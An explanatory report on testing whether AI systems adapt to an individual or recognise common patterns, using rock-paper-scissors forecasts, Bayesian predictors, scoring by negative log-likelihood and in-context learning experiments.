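# How to tell whether an AI system has adapted to a particular person or is repeating common patterns from its training data

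## What it means to imitate a particular person

An AI system may play, choose or answer much as a particular person does because it has used evidence about that person, or because it does what most people would do and the person happens to do the same. The output can be identical either way, so researchers in psychology, game-playing AI and language modelling have developed comparisons that tell the two cases apart.

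After thirty rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a program, a player might say that it "plays like me". She could mean that its moves resemble hers, either in how often it plays each one or in the order it plays them. She could mean that it predicts her moves, giving a high probability to the one she is about to make. Or she could mean that it changes its play in response to hers. Any one of these claims can be true when the other two are false.

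A rock-paper-scissors program with a fixed script that favours rock will resemble a player who also favours rock, but it makes no forecasts and would have played the same thirty moves against anyone. A second program records a sealed forecast of the player's move before each round and is right far more than a third of the time, but it picks its own moves with a random number generator, so it predicts her without resembling her or reacting to her.

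A system can just as easily react to a person without predicting what she will do. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) uses data from games that people played against simple bots. One kind of bot followed a fixed rule nine times in ten, such as playing whatever would have beaten the opponent's previous move. Such a bot's moves depend almost entirely on the person it is playing, but it doesn't predict her moves, and it responds to her the same way in round 300 as in round two.

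Two of the claims can also be true of the same system. In a 1953 memo quoted in Boing Boing's *can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023), the information theorist Claude Shannon described a machine that guesses whether a person will push a lever left or right. The machine distinguishes eight situations, according to whether the player won or lost each of the last two plays and whether she changed her choice between them. For each situation, it records whether she then repeated her choice or switched, and predicts that she will do the same again. It guesses at random until it has found a pattern, or if she does not repeat the pattern at least twice. Shannon's machine predicts its opponent and adjusts to her, but it never plays her role, so the question of whether it plays like her hardly arises. In rock-paper-scissors, prediction even leads a program to play differently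 from its opponent, since it should throw paper when it predicts rock.

A player's sense of being imitated is weak evidence that a system has imitated that player. *Mirror Mode in Fire Emblem* (2025) reports an experiment with a strategy game in which participants fought an enemy that had learned its tactics by imitating either their own play (the experimental group) or another player's (the control group). People in the experimental group noticed mirrored habits, such as hanging back or retreating, but a few people in the control group also recognised their own strategies. Participants' experience of the game differed very little between the groups. Participants overall saw the enemy shift from attack to defence, so much of what they noticed may have been a way of playing that many people share.

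### Five explanations for a good guess

Suppose that the program really does predict the player's next move well. At least five things could lie behind its success:

- Population pattern, a regularity in how people in general behave: the program expects rock in the first round because people tend to open with rock.
- Type recognition, which places a person in a familiar group and predicts what that group does: the player keeps winning moves and drops losing ones, so the program forecasts what players of that sort usually do next.
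- Prior exposure, where the system met this very person's behaviour in training and recalls it: her old tournament games were in the training data, and the program continues them.
- Local copying, which repeats or continues recent moves without any estimate of the person's tendencies: she has just thrown paper three times, so the program expects paper again.
- Person-specific adaptation: she has gone to scissors after nearly every tie, unlike other players of her sort, and the program's forecast of scissors after a tie has risen as the ties piled up.

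To count as adapted to a particular person, a program must change its predictions or actions because of evidence about her, and the changed predictions must fit her better than they fit others of the same type. A forecast that shifts as the record grows, but would fit any player who repeats winning moves equally well, meets only the first condition. The explanations can also combine. A program might start from the population pattern, identify the player's type after ten rounds and learn her habit with ties after twenty-five.

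People do seem to have individual patterns. *Multi-AI competing and winning against humans in iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (2020) describes 300-round games with 52 people, in which a simple statistical model that used a fixed number of previous rounds could beat most of the players. However, the model that did best varied greatly from person to person.

Prior exposure is the easiest of the five to overlook, because a person may not know that the system has encountered her before. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* describes a test of Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from 2024. Given 143 words from an article by the journalist Timothy B. Lee that was too recent for it to have seen, the model named Lee as the author, presumably because its training data included enough of his earlier writing to make his style recognisable. But when it was asked to continue the article, it imitated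 him poorly. The article adds that models of this kind are much better at imitating broad character types that are common in training data. A model can evidently recognise a person's writing without being able to imitate it well, and a convincing imitation of a type may be mistaken for a convincing imitation of an individual.

### How a language model picks up a pattern

Many of these systems are language models, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Developers train the model on an enormous body of text by comparing its prediction at each point with the token that actually follows, then adjusting the weights to make that token more probable. In Understanding AI's example, the model learns to give "mat" a high probability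 after "The cat sat on the".

A language model can also continue the written record of a game. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used a prompt that announced a repeated game, asked for a guess at the next move and listed the rounds so far as pairs of letters. What the model has learned about how such lists tend to run will shape its guess, and the particular list in the prompt may shape it as well.

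After this training, a model's output can change in two ways. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (Xu, Dai and Zhang, 2026) represents the output as a draw from P(X | θ, C), where θ is the model's weights and C is the context, the material in its input. Fine-tuning is further training that changes θ. In-context learning is a change in output that comes from C while θ stays fixed. A model with thirty rounds in its prompt may forecast round thirty-one quite differently from round one, but the difference disappears if developers delete the record of those rounds, because the weights have not changed. If they had instead fine-tuned the model on those rounds, anything it gained would remain after they deleted the record.

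Chat products that seem to remember their users nearly always rely on context. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026) explains that the application stores notes about the user and sends them to an unchanged model with each new message. These notes may be wrong. In one example, a user with a gluten allergy asks for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake, and the system infers that the user no longer has the allergy. Because the system responds to its record of the user, this error makes its answers fit her worse. Some companies do train the model itself. AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure* describes Engram, which launched publicly in 2026 and trains models on each customer's own information.

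*The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) applies the term "in-context learning" wherever earlier parts of a sequence help with predictions later in it. This ranges from simply reproducing a stored item after a delay to learning a task from worked examples or taking on a role. Local copying and person-specific adaptation both count, so showing that a model "learns in context" doesn't show which of them occurred. The paper also describes cases in which a model performs a task accurately although the answers in its prompt are random. In those cases, the examples may only have pointed the model to a task it had already learned in training, much as a few moves may point it to a familiar type of player.

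Researchers do not yet fully understand why context has this power. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) shows that running a transformer block, the repeating unit of most current language models, with the context present is mathematically equivalent to running it without the context but with slightly altered weights. The stored weights do not change, and the effect lasts only for that calculation.

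### Scoring a forecast

To compare explanations, researchers need a score for predictions. Counting correct guesses throws away too much, since a forecaster who gave rock a probability of 0.4 and one who gave it 0.95 get the same credit when rock appears. The usual alternative is negative log-likelihood (NLL), the average of minus the logarithm of the probability given to what the person actually did:

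NLL = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

Here n is the number of rounds, and p₁ is the probability that the forecaster gave, before round one, to the move the person then made. A lower score is better. A round scores 0.69 if the forecaster gave the person's move a probability of 0.5, and 0.22 if it gave 0.8. A forecaster with no information, who gives each of the three moves a probability of one third, scores 1.10 in every round.

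Negative log-likelihood (NLL) heavily penalizes confident predictions that turn out to be wrong. A forecaster who gives the player's actual move a probability of 0.5 in each of four rounds has an average NLL of 0.69. A second forecaster gives it 0.8 in three rounds and 0.1 in the fourth. The NLL for that fourth round is 2.30, which raises the second forecaster's average to 0.74, a worse score than the first's despite better predictions in three of the four rounds. Language-model training reduces the same quantity, measured on tokens instead of moves.

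An NLL well under 1.10 over thirty rounds shows that the forecaster has picked up some predictive information, but any of the five explanations could account for this.

### Whose patterns, and from what evidence

People who doubt that a program has learned anything about them often call what it does "pattern-matching", a term that excludes almost nothing. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, concede that if patterns at any level of abstraction count, essentially everything in their experiments is pattern-matching, and they ask instead what kinds of patterns models learn. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, note that the term is used dismissively to mean shallow association, as when a model infers that a glass will break because "glass" and "break" often occur together. They prefer to use it for the way neural networks,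 including human brains, solve problems in general.

Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, define pattern-matching more narrowly, as recognizing that two fragments of input always lead to the same result when the rest of the input stays constant. In the game, a program would be matching patterns in this sense if it treated "lost with rock" and "lost with paper" as interchangeable because the same reaction had followed both. This definition makes the idea testable, but it does not distinguish between an equivalence found in the reactions of a million strangers and one found in the reactions of a single opponent.

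Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) show in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching* how far a model can get with patterns learned from other people. They took an American football item on the day ESPN posted it, replaced most of its content words with nonsense, and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro turn it back into English. The numbers were left intact, and the model correctly turned "88 plonges for 884 spelchs" into 88 receptions for 884 yards. It also recovered a one-year deal for $12 million. However, it named the teams as the Giants and the Eagles instead of the Steelers and the Dolphins. Patterns from other sports reports helped the model reconstruct much of a text it had never seen, but they also led it to fill in plausible details that were wrong. An imitation of a person can likewise capture the sort of person they are but get the individual wrong.

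Adapting to a particular person is also pattern-matching. A program that learns that a player goes to scissors after a tie has matched a pattern. The useful distinction is whose patterns a system uses and what evidence it learned them from. An online rock-paper-scissors game from the New York Times had two modes that differed in this evidence. In novice mode, according to *NY Times is the new sponsor of a rock-paper-scissors supercomputer* (2011), the computer worked only from the current player's moves, with no access to stored games. Veteran mode added a database of past play, which FlowingData's *Test your Rock-Paper-Scissors strategy against the machine* puts at more than 200,000 rounds. A player who kept losing could have felt that the computer was reading her in either mode, even though only novice mode relied solely on her own moves.

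*Population-based Evaluation* draws a similar contrast with 43 rock-paper-scissors bots. It trains some predictors on a single bot each and another on the whole population, without revealing the bots' identities. The population predictor can tell its opponents apart only by their moves, which is a very pure form of type recognition.

Nobody can look up the setting directly in a language model, and Zimmerman and colleagues stress that plausible output does not reveal the process that produced it. They propose using tasks on which the rival explanations predict different answers. The tests of imitation likewise start with what each explanation predicts about the next move. Further tests use patterns that are new to the model, forecasts of the average person, and the removal or swapping of a person's history. Chess and live play then provide ways to apply these comparisons to real people. The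 report then covers what matching behaviour can show about the process behind it, and how to look for that process inside the model.

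## What each explanation predicts about the next move

To compare the five explanations, researchers can write each one as a rule that takes the record of play so far and returns a probability for the next move. Most of these rules are versions of one formula:

p(next move | history) = ∫ p(next move | θ, history) p(θ | history) dθ

Here θ stands for a person's tendencies, such as how often she repeats a move that has just won. (In the earlier formula for a language model's output, θ stood for the model's weights.) The first term on the right is the probability that someone with tendencies θ would make a certain move next. The second is the probability, given her record, that θ describes her. The integral averages the first term over all values of θ, giving more weight to those that fit her record.

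*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) applied this formula to language models, with a hidden "concept" in place of a person's tendencies. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", the model GPT-3 continues "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". On this account, the examples make it probable that the text pairs names with nationalities, and the model predicts the next word on that basis. In a game, the examples are the recorded moves, and the hidden concept is the player's tendencies.

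The second term comes from Bayes' rule:

p(θ | history) ∝ p(history | θ) p(θ)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The prior, p(θ), is the probability that the player has tendencies θ, estimated before she has made a move. A system with no data on her can only base this estimate on other people. Her own play then updates the prior through p(history | θ), the probability that someone with tendencies θ would have produced her record.

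### Three forecasts for one player

Suppose people repeat a winning move 60% of the time on average, but one player does so 80% of the time. After each of her wins, a forecaster estimates the probability that she will repeat the move.

The population rule always gives 0.60. In the formula, its prior puts all its weight on a single value of θ, so no record can change the prediction.

The next two rules do respond to her record. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, call them the memorising predictor and the generalising predictor, and illustrate them with urns of coloured balls. A memorising predictor has a list of the urns from its training. It averages their contents, giving more weight to urns that better explain the balls drawn so far. A generalising predictor has a continuous prior over all the urns that could have come from the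 same source, so it can fit one that was never in training. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, drew the same contrast earlier for models that fit lines to data.

In the simplest form of type recognition, a memorising predictor might have a list of two types of player. One type repeats winning moves 70% of the time and has a prior weight of 0.75. The other repeats them 30% of the time and has a weight of 0.25. The average forecast is 0.60, the same as the population rule. If the player repeats her first winning move, the weights become proportional to 0.75 × 0.7 and 0.25 × 0.3, which makes them 0.875 and 0.125, and the forecast rises to 0.65. After 16 repeats in 20 wins, almost all the weight is on the first type and the forecast is 0.70. It can't go any higher, because neither type repeats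 winning moves more than 70% of the time.

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) applies the same kind of updating to opponents in repeated games. It assumes that the prior gives some weight to the opponent's true strategy, a condition game theorists call a "grain of truth". Kang's theorems about equilibrium exclude rock-paper-scissors, but the need for such a condition is more general. The two-type predictor fails this condition because it gives a rate of 0.8 a starting weight of zero, and updating only multiplies that weight, so no amount of evidence can raise it.

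A generalising predictor could instead start from a Beta(6,4) distribution, which covers every repeat rate between 0 and 1 and has an average of 0.60. Starting there is equivalent to having already seen six repeats in ten wins. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) sets out the update rule for coin flips, which also applies here. After k repeats in n wins, the distribution becomes Beta(6 + k, 4 + n − k), and the forecast is (6 + k)/(10 + n). The forecast is therefore 22/30, or 0.733, after 16 repeats in 20 wins, and 166/210, or 0.790, after 160 in 200.

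| Wins so far | Repeats | Population rule | Memorising predictor (two types) | Generalising predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.600 | 0.690 | 0.667 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.600 | 0.699 | 0.700 |
| 20 | 16 | 0.600 | 0.700 | 0.733 |
| 200 | 160 | 0.600 | 0.700 | 0.790 |

For the first few wins, the memorising predictor is closer to the player's true rate, because a couple of repeats are enough to identify the better of two types. The generalising predictor becomes more accurate than the memorising one at about ten wins. Someone who wins a third of her rounds would have about ten wins by the end of the thirty-round game described earlier, so the two forecasts would then be practically identical.

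### Prior exposure and local copying

If the memorising predictor has had prior exposure to the player, its list includes an entry for her with a rate of 0.8. If something identifies her at the start, such as her name or an unusual opening, the predictor gives that entry nearly all the weight, and its forecast is about 0.80 at her first win. A generalising predictor's forecast is still 0.60 at that point. After 200 wins the two forecasts differ by only 0.01, so signs of prior exposure are easiest to see in the early forecasts.

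Local copying makes the forecast change sharply after a single switch. A rule that gives a probability of 0.8 to whatever the player did after her previous win drops its forecast of a repeat from 0.80 to 0.20 when she switches once. After 200 wins, the same switch moves the generalising predictor only from 0.790 to 0.787. Copying also works badly on this player if her choices are independent of each other. Her responses to consecutive wins then match only 68% of the time, and the copying rule's negative log-likelihood (NLL) averages 0.67. The population rule, which ignores her completely, does better at 0.59, and a forecaster that always gives the true 0.8 scores 0.50.

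Copying and counting everything are the two ends of a continuous range. Gupta and colleagues multiply the old counts by a discount factor γ before adding each new observation, so every observation counts equally when γ = 1 and only the latest counts when γ = 0, which is pure copying. They gave language models sequences of 100 coin flips in which the chance of heads fell from 75% to 25% halfway through. The undiscounted update matched the general shape of the models' forecasts, but a γ slightly below 1 matched them better. The models also began with a bias towards heads, and Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the departures from Bayesian forecasts to such faulty priors. Models also responded to accumulating flips in *BayesBench* (2026), where their forecasts for coins with different biases drew apart.

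Discounting old rounds makes sense when people change. The generalising predictor above assumes that the player's rate of repeating stays fixed. If she dropped to repeating 40% of the time after her 200th win, its forecast would still be about 0.76 twenty wins later. With discounting, the forecast would adjust sooner but would be noisier while her play is steady.

### How many wins it takes to tell them apart

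The forecasts differ, but the player's moves are partly random, so it takes a number of wins to show which forecast is better. The simplest comparison is between the population rule and a predictor that gives her true rate of 0.8 from the start. On average, the second predictor's NLL is lower by

0.8 ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.4) = 0.0915

per win. The unit is the nat, the unit of information for natural logarithms. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, explain that such differences add up over a record to the "weight of evidence", the logarithm of how many times more probable one predictor made the record than the other did. Evidence of 20 to 1 corresponds to ln 20, or about 3.00 nats. Dividing 3.00 by 0.0915 gives about 33 wins.

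Williams (2026), in *Bits per Spike as a Betting Game*, derives the same division for models of nerve cells by imagining a gambler who starts with one unit of money. Before each observation, the gambler divides all the money among the possible outcomes according to the better model's probabilities, at odds set by the baseline. Here, each repeat multiplies the money by 0.8/0.6, or about 1.33, and each switch multiplies it by 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. If the baseline is correct, the chance that the total ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20, so 20 to 1 is a counterpart to the usual 5% significance level. Because this limit covers the whole game, a researcher may check the total after every observation and stop as soon as it reaches 20.

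Beating type recognition takes much longer. Once the memorising predictor has settled on 0.70, the average gain from using 0.8 instead is

0.8 ln(0.8/0.7) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) = 0.0257

nats per win, so 20-to-1 evidence takes about 117 wins. A player who wins a third of her rounds needs about 100 rounds to rule out the population rule and about 350 to rule out her type. Even the 300-round games mentioned earlier would usually fall short of the second figure. The gain does at least continue for as long as she plays. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, point out that a predictor built for the wrong family of sources pays a loss that does not vanish with more data. In one of their tests, such a predictor was still losing about 2.3 bits per token after 1,024 tokens.

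Both figures are too favourable to adaptation, because no real system starts out with the player's true rate. The generalising predictor has to learn it, and its early forecasts lower its total score. If she repeats exactly 80% of the time, its total is still slightly behind the memorising predictor's after 20 wins, although its current forecast is already better. The totals are equal at a little over 50 wins, and the generalising predictor reaches 20 to 1 at just under 200 wins.

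The figures of 33 and 117 are also approximate averages, and an unlucky run of switches can delay the result considerably. *Closed-Form Power and Sample Size Calculations for Bayes Factors* (2024) addresses the stricter aim of choosing a sample size that gives a high probability of compelling evidence. A planned session would need about 60 of this player's wins for a four-in-five chance of ending with 20-to-1 evidence against the population rule, and about 225 for the same chance against her type. All these calculations treat her wins as independent. If she repeats and switches in streaks, each win adds less new information, and more wins are probably needed.

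### When no amount of play is enough

Now suppose that the player's true rate is 0.7. The memorising predictor settles on 0.70 because that is her type. The generalising predictor heads for 0.70 because that is what she does, reaching 0.667 after 14 repeats in 20 wins and 0.695 after 140 in 200. A predictor that gives her true rate gains

0.7 ln(0.7/0.7) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.3) = 0

nats per win over her type. Dividing 3.00 by zero gives no finite number of wins. However long she plays, the accuracy of the forecasts can't show whether a system has learned her rate or only recognised her type.

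The early forecasts still differ because the priors are not equally concentrated, but this difference provides little evidence. Feder and Urbanke compared two such predictors on coins that came up heads either 20% or 80% of the time. One had only those two rates in its prior, and the other started with every rate equally probable. Over 256 predictions, the two-rate predictor gained a total of 2.29 bits over the other, which is evidence of only about 5 to 1. Small neural networks trained on the two kinds of prior differed by almost exactly the same amount. Some of the more complicated families that Feder and Urbanke study cannot be told apart even with unlimited data, because they can produce the same sources.

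Kang allows for a similar ambiguity in games. An agent can play well without identifying its opponent's exact strategy, as long as it narrows the possibilities to strategies that have the same consequences for its own future payoffs. This leaves open the question of imitation, since a program could beat this player at rock-paper-scissors using only an accurate description of her type.

### Choosing people, situations and amounts of data

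A test of adaptation should therefore use people who differ from their type, because the evidence from each win grows roughly with the square of that difference. It takes about 26 wins to distinguish a player who repeats 90% of the time from the 70% type, but nearly 490 to distinguish one who repeats 75% of the time. If most participants are close to their types, a system that adapts perfectly will barely beat one that only recognises types, and an average over everyone may hide the difference between the two systems.

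Researchers should select these people using one set of games and test the system on another. A player whose true rate is 0.7 will repeat their move after at least 16 of 20 wins about 24% of the time. Someone selected for such a result may be typical, and the system would then have no individual pattern to predict in the next set of games.

The choice of situation can matter even more. The player with a rate of 0.7 is typical after a win, but she may be unusual after a tie. If her type follows a tie with scissors 40% of the time and she does so 90% of the time, a predictor that gives her true rate gains 0.55 nats per tie, and about six ties are enough for 20-to-1 evidence. Rounds in which every explanation gives the same forecast don't help tell them apart, however many there are. It is therefore best to write down each explanation's forecasts before the test and look for the situations where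 they differ most.

Researchers should also fix the amount of data in advance so that they can interpret a negative result. The gambler's guarantee lets them stop at any time, but it only limits false alarms, where the baseline is correct and the evidence reaches 20 to 1 by luck. It doesn't help them interpret a test that never reaches 20 to 1. If the test is expected to need 117 wins, a lack of strong evidence against type recognition after 30 wins means very little. After 400 wins, it would be a serious problem for the claim that the system had adapted to a player with a rate of 0.8.

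The predictors must also be chosen in advance. A rate fitted to the complete record always scores at least as well on it as any rate chosen beforehand, even if the player is typical. Polson and colleagues show that scores built from one-step-ahead forecasts carry the guarantee against false alarms, while scores fitted to a whole sample do not in general. Each forecast may use only earlier rounds.

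### A difference of degree

Adaptation always starts from a population prior, so it never completely replaces what the system expects of people in general. The generalising predictor's forecast is a weighted average of the population's 0.60 and the player's own observed rate:

forecast = [10/(10 + n)] × 0.60 + [n/(10 + n)] × (observed rate)

After 20 wins, a third of the weight is still on the population. After 200, just under 5% is.

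How quickly that share falls depends on the prior. A Beta(60,40) distribution also averages 0.60, but it acts like 100 imaginary wins instead of ten. After 16 repeats in 20 wins, its forecast is only 0.633, and it takes 160 repeats in 200 wins to reach the 0.733 that the weaker prior reached after 20. In a short test, a system with this prior would look much like the population rule, even though it is adapting. A strong prior can still be useful if nearly everyone repeats winning moves about 60% of the time, because a run of 16 in 20 is then more likely to be luck and a cautious forecast will be right more often.

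Type recognition can become finer in the same way. A memorising predictor with nine types, at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, would settle on 0.8 for this player and closely match the generalising predictor. With a thousand types, almost every player would be close to one of them. Evidence that a system has gone beyond types therefore applies only to the set of types tested, and a test is only as demanding as the best type-based predictor it includes.

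A single model may also combine the two approaches. Wurgaft and colleagues describe a trained network's predictions as a weighted average of those from a memorising predictor and a generalising predictor. The weights depend on how varied the training tasks were and how long training lasted.

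## Testing whether a model learns a new pattern or recognises an old one

A real player's habits may all be common in a model's training data. If so, we can't use her games to test whether the model can learn a new habit. Researchers who study in-context learning avoid this problem by making up the patterns themselves, so they know which ones the model could have learned in training.

### Scrambled labels and arbitrary labels

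Suppose a prompt contains a few film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative", and then a new review for the model to label. The examples could show the model that the task is to judge sentiment, which it can already do. They could also show it which label goes with which sort of review. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, call these two abilities task recognition and task learning. A model that relied only on task recognition would give the same answer if the reviews and labels were in separate lists, because it doesn't use how they are paired.

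Pan and colleagues wrote each prompt in three versions. In the version with correct labels, a model can both recognise the task and learn from the examples. In the scrambled version, they drew each label at random, so a glowing review might be labelled "negative". The pairing of reviews and labels then holds no information, so a model that still beats chance must be recognising the task. In the arbitrary version, they removed the wording that gave the task away and replaced the labels with symbols such as 0 and 1. Recognising sentiment is no longer enough, because only the examples show which symbol stands for which class. They drew a new assignment of symbols for every prompt because models tended to associate 0 with negative reviews.

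The researchers tested models with between 350 million and 175 billion weights on 16 sets of classification tasks. With scrambled labels, accuracy hardly changed with the size of the model or the number of examples. The smallest GPT-3 model scored about ten percentage points above chance with eight examples. With arbitrary labels, extra examples gave small models almost no improvement but steeply raised the accuracy of the largest models. Given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with arbitrary symbols as with the correct labels. Accuracy improved more slowly on harder tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

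These models are now old, but the design can also be used for games. Shuffling a player's responses among the situations she faced is like scrambling the labels, and renaming the moves is like using arbitrary symbols. The results also suggest looking at how performance changes with more data, which is where the memorising and generalising predictors differed in the earlier example. Recognition and learning also seem to rely on different parts of the model. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) traced the two abilities to different attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another.

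### How much was left to learn

A weakness of the arbitrary version is that the reviews are still in ordinary English, so a model can recognise that they differ in sentiment and only has to work out which of two symbols means "positive". To avoid this, *ICL CIPHERS* (Fang, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) disguises the inputs instead. One version replaces many of the words consistently, so that "school" always becomes "apple", for example. The other replaces the same words with a different random word each time they appear. Only the consistent version has a code that a model could learn, so the difference in accuracy between the two measures learning.

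With 20 examples, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 labelled 72.3% of Amazon reviews correctly under the consistent code and 64.7% under the random one. The gap grew from 4.7 points with five examples to 10.1 with 50. On two other tasks, completing a sentence and working out what a pronoun refers to, the gap never exceeded 3.4 points, and a 70-billion-parameter model showed no larger gaps. The model did learn, but most of its accuracy came from what it could still recognise.

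Researchers can also make the prompt contradict the training by flipping the labels, so that every good review is "negative" and every bad one "positive". *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) explains that flipping differs from scrambling because the model is supposed to adopt the wrong-looking rule. Findings on small models appear to conflict. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) concludes that they cannot flip their labels, while *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* found that even models with 1.2 to 1.4 billion weights improved when given flipped examples.

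*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) suggests a way to reconcile these findings. Gao and Gao ran each prompt with normal and flipped labels and measured the model's margin, which is the log-probability of the label that fits the examples minus that of the other label. Half the sum of the two margins is the part that follows the examples, and half the difference is the part that follows the meaning of the words. In the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion weights, these parts were 1.07 and 1.10 nats, so they almost cancelled out when the labels were flipped. In the 8-billion-weight model they were 3.90 and 2.85 nats, so the margin favoured the flipped labels. A small model can therefore respond to flipped examples, but too weakly to reverse its answer. Further training as a chat assistant made both parts about 2.5 times larger in the 4-billion-weight model, so their ratio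 barely changed.

A model's forecast of a player's next move may similarly mix her record with the population's habits. Comparing its forecasts for two players with opposite habits can separate the two influences.

### How varied the training has to be

Raventós and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch, so they could control the training data, which experiments on finished language models can't do. Each task was a linear regression problem with its own set of eight weights, and each target was the weighted sum of eight input numbers plus some noise. The network saw up to 16 examples of a task and had to predict each target from its inputs and the examples before it. The researchers varied the number of different tasks in training, up to about a million, and then tested the networks on weights they had never encountered.

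Networks trained on up to about 64 (2⁶) tasks behaved like the memorising predictor, doing very well on familiar tasks and badly on new ones. Networks trained on more tasks behaved more like the generalising predictor, and those trained on 32,768 (2¹⁵) solved new tasks about as well as the best possible method. They did so even on new tasks halfway between two familiar ones, where a network trained on 32 tasks did no better than the memorising predictor.

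The effect of extra training also reversed at a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks. Below it, more examples of the same tasks brought the networks' predictions closer to those of the memorising predictor, and above it, closer to those of the generalising predictor. The shift towards generalising is surprising because memorising would still have scored slightly better on the training tasks, and the training objective didn't reward solving new ones.

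Wurgaft and colleagues offered an explanation in 2025. They used three settings: the urns of coloured balls described earlier, linear regression, and a classification task in which the network could either recall an item's label from training or look it up earlier in the sequence. In all three, networks moved between the same two predictors, and the balance depended on accuracy and complexity. The memorising predictor fits the training data better, but it is more complex because it has to store every task. In simplified notation, the log-odds in favour of memorising are

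log-odds = γN^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK

Here N is the amount of training, ΔL is the memorising predictor's average advantage in accuracy on the training tasks, and ΔK is the penalty for its extra complexity. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the formula's three constants (α, γ and one inside ΔK) to the networks' predictions. Early in training, the complexity penalty dominates and the network generalises. The first term grows with N, so the network may later shift towards memorising. More varied tasks reduce ΔL and increase ΔK, which delays this shift more than proportionally. Wider networks had a smaller complexity penalty and memorised more.

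The formula predicted the networks' outputs closely, with an R² of 0.97 for regression, a rank correlation of 0.97 for the urns and 92% agreement for classification. Wurgaft and colleagues' results conflict with the earlier work on one point. Raventós and colleagues found that above the threshold, further training only brought networks closer to the generalising predictor, but Wurgaft and colleagues observed a slow drift towards memorising even when the tasks were very varied.

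Both studies show that the same kind of network can end up recognising old patterns or learning new ones, depending on its training. They don't show which a commercial language model does when it is shown how someone plays. It is unclear how to count the tasks in a large body of text, let alone the kinds of player. A larger model isn't necessarily better at adapting, since extra capacity can make memorising easier. The practical way to find out whether a model is learning or recognising is to test it, once trained, on a pattern it can't have memorised.

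### Newer models and invented material

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested on a large scale whether models could learn from material they were unlikely to have seen in training. Experts wrote 500 documents containing invented, altered or very obscure material, such as the complete legal system of a fictional country, and 1,899 tasks that depended on them. Without the documents, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks, which shows that recall was almost useless. With them, ten leading models of the time solved 17.2% on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. *From Context to Skills* (2026) later reported 21.0% for Claude Opus 4.5.

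The models did worst in the category where they had to find patterns in data or work within a simulated environment, solving only 11.8% of those tasks. This category most resembles learning a player's habits. However, a model could learn the pattern and still fail the task, because graders checked each answer against about 17 criteria on average and some failures came from not following instructions. The scores are therefore best read as a lower limit on how much the models learned.

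Other results look far more impressive but are weaker evidence of learning. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro needed only six trials to complete the first hidden rule in an easy version of the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. In this test, a person must work out from feedback whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number. The test is standard in psychology and has only a few possible rules, so a predictor with a short list of them could do just as well.

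*Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on patterns unlikely to appear in any list. The models had to continue sequences of the letters A, B and C in which the probability of each letter depended on the previous one, two, four or eight letters. When the pattern depended on up to four letters, the continuations often reflected it. When it depended on eight, performance fell sharply for most models, even with 2,048 letters to learn from. A simple program that counted what followed each combination remained comparatively stable, so the sequences contained enough information to detect the pattern. Stating the rule in the prompt didn't reliably solve the problem, which suggests that some models had trouble applying a long rule as well as discovering it.

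### An invented habit for a game

Researchers can combine these designs into a test for rock-paper-scissors. They give the moves new names, such as nar, pel and vosk, and reassign the names at random for each run. The model then cannot apply what it has learned about people's fondness for rock. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) goes further in a different game, with prompts that label the moves "action A" and "action B" and use irregular payoffs such as 4.2 and 9.6 points.

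Even when the moves have new names, the model can still use who won each round to predict that winners will repeat their moves. The player's habit must therefore be one that few people have. Imagine a scripted player who repeats a winning move 85% of the time if it was nar or pel, but only 10% of the time if it was vosk. If she wins equally often with each move, she repeats 60% of her winning moves overall, which is exactly the population rate in the earlier example, so her overall rate would not reveal the habit. Overall rates can also make a wrongly identified strategy look correct. In Wang and colleagues' rock-paper-scissors experiments, 42% of wrongly identified strategies still matched the player's move frequencies almost exactly.

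Researchers can search records of human games to check that the habit is rare. Drawing the habit at random from a large set is also safer than picking one that seems strange, because other people may have thought of the same one and written about it.

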